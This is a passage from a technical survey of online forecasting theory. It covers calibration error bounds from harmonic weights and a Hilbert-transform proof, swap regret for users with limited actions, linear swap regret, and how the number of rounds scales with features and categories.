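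Because $p_s$ is an average of outcomes up to round $s$, its calibration error measures how the outcomes after round $s$ differ from the earlier ones. The error is large only if the two differ at many time scales at once, which cannot happen for most $s$. Fishelson and Mohri prove this with a version of the discrete Hilbert transform, a matrix whose entries $1/(2(t-s)-1)$ are positive for rounds $t$ after $s$ and negative for the others. With these entries as weights and outcomes of length at most 1, the weighted differences add up to at most $\tfrac\pi2T$ over all $s$, even though the absolute values of the weights for a single $s$ add up to about $\log T$. Rescaling the weights to probabilities divides the differences by about $\tfrac12\log T$, so the average error is of order $1/\log T$.

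| What the forecaster predicts | Error measure | Rounds before | Rounds with harmonic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of $K$ categories | $\ell_1$ | $K^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2)}$ | $K^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ |
| A vector in the unit ball | Euclidean | $e^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2)}$ | $e^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ |
| $m$ yes-or-no events at once | largest gap over the events | $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(m)}$ | $m^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ |

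The last row is the largest change, since all earlier methods for many simultaneous events needed exponentially many rounds in $m$.

For swap regret under squared loss, the gain is smaller. Two points of the simplex are at most $\sqrt2$ apart, so their squared distance is at most $\sqrt2$ times their distance. The number of rounds is therefore $e^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$, which removes only the factor $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ from TreeCal's exponent. With the constants in the proof, an average swap regret of 0.1 takes about $10^{174}$ rounds, compared with the $5\times10^{35}$ above.

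(Fishelson and Mohri disclose that the idea of averaging twice was their own, and that the language model Gemini 3 Deep Think helped them simplify it to harmonic weights and develop the Hilbert transform proof.)

### Users with a limited number of actions

Much smaller bounds are possible if each user has only $k$ actions and the benchmark swaps actions instead of forecasts. For three categories, *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* gives a polynomial-time forecaster that keeps every such user's swap regret to order $\sqrt{kT\log T}$ without knowing $k$. The best earlier bound was of order $kT^{5/8}$, up to logarithmic factors, and its algorithm had a running time exponential in $T$.

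The forecasts for three categories lie in a triangle, and a user's best responses divide it into at most $k$ polygons, one for each action. As before, the user's regret is low if the forecast errors nearly cancel within each polygon. The forecaster can ensure this without knowing the polygons by making the errors nearly cancel on every triangle it could draw with the grid points, because the $k$ polygons can be cut into only about $k$ triangles in total. The error on a triangle containing $m$ forecasts is of order $\sqrt m$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the total error is of order $\sqrt{kT}$, up to logarithms.

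For three categories, the grid method's swap regret under squared loss is of order $\sqrt T$, so its $\ell_1$ error is at most of order $\sqrt{T\cdot\sqrt T}=T^{3/4}$. This guarantee covers users with any number of actions, but the $\sqrt{kT}$ bound for users with $k$ actions is smaller when $k$ is below $\sqrt T$, which is 1,000 after a million rounds.

In higher dimensions, cutting the regions into simplices takes up to about $k^{\lceil n/2\rceil}$ pieces, which raises the bound to $k^{\lceil n/2\rceil/2}\sqrt T$ for fixed $n$. If the forecaster knows an upper bound on $k$, it can instead control the total error for every division of the grid into $k$ regions. This reduces the regret to order $n\sqrt{kT\log T}$, but the number of divisions grows like $T^{kn^2}$, so the method is impractical.

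With two categories, Hu and Wu's forecaster needs no bound on the number of actions $k$. With more categories, some dependence on $k$ is probably unavoidable. The paper constructs a user with about $T$ actions whose swap regret controls the square of the calibration error. If a forecaster kept every user's swap regret to order $T^{1-\delta}$ for all $k$, with the same $\delta$ for any number of categories $n$, its $\ell_1$ calibration error would be at most of order $T^{1-\delta/2}$. Such a forecaster would be a breakthrough, because the exponents of the known grid methods approach 1 as $n$ grows. It would not contradict Peng's lower bound, because the constants could still grow quickly with $n$.

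### Linear swaps

Limiting the replacement rules also weakens the benchmark. *Linear swap regret* allows only rules $\phi(p)=Mp+a$, with a matrix $M$ and a vector $a$, that map the action set into itself. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability*, study it for losses that are linear in the action, so their results don't benefit from curvature.

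Such a rule has $n(n+1)$ free parameters. External regret over a set with $D$ dimensions is at most of order $\sqrt{DT}$, up to logarithms, which suggests a rate of $n\sqrt T$. An older method achieves this rate by learning a good rule $\phi$ and playing a point that $\phi$ leaves unchanged, much as the Blum–Mansour reduction plays a stationary distribution. But learning the rule is intractable in general. Anagnostides and colleagues achieve order $n\sqrt T$ with an algorithm that is efficient except for an initial rescaling of the action set, which may be slow. The previous efficient method had a bound of order $n^4\sqrt T$ or worse.

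They also prove that for some centrally symmetric sets no method can do better once $T$ is at least of order $n^4$. Their action set has two parts. In the first, the player either has high regret or must keep moving between many corners. This movement gives linear rules more information to use in the second. The lower bound does not apply to the simplex, where the Blum–Mansour method already achieves order $\sqrt{nT\log n}$.

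Low linear swap regret does not imply calibration. With two categories, a linear rule that maps $[0,1]$ into itself cannot increase the differences between forecasts. The rule $\phi(p)=\tfrac13p+\tfrac13$ can correct an overconfident forecaster who says 0.2 and 0.8 when the true frequencies are 0.4 and 0.6. But an underconfident forecaster who says 0.4 and 0.6 when the frequencies are 0.2 and 0.8 has no linear swap regret under squared loss, because the rule needed to correct those forecasts, $3p-1$, maps some forecasts outside $[0,1]$.

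### Features and categories compared

More categories affect the bound mainly by multiplying the number of buckets, since each copy's external regret stays almost unchanged. More features add no buckets and affect the bound by making each copy's task harder.

A single calculation covers both. Let each copy run ridge regression on $d$ features, with one weight vector per category, and move its forecast to the nearest point of the simplex. The squared forecast error, which scales the cost of each round in the earlier proof, is now at most 2, so a copy's regret is still of order $d\log T$ if the total size of the weights is bounded. Up to logarithms, pseudo swap regret is then at most of order

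$$\varepsilon^{-n}d+\varepsilon^2T,$$

and the best grid gives

$$d^{\,2/(n+2)}\;T^{\,n/(n+2)}.$$

With two categories this is $d^{2/3}T^{1/3}$. Setting the average regret to $\delta$ and solving for $T$ gives

$$T=d\left(\frac1\delta\right)^{(n+2)/2}.$$

The number of rounds is proportional to the number of features but exponential in the number of categories. For $\delta=0.01$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives:

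| Categories | 1 feature | 10 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 6 | $10^7$ | $10^8$ | $10^9$ |
| 11 | $10^{12}$ | $10^{13}$ | $10^{14}$ |

At this accuracy, adding one category increases the number of rounds as much as having ten times as many features.
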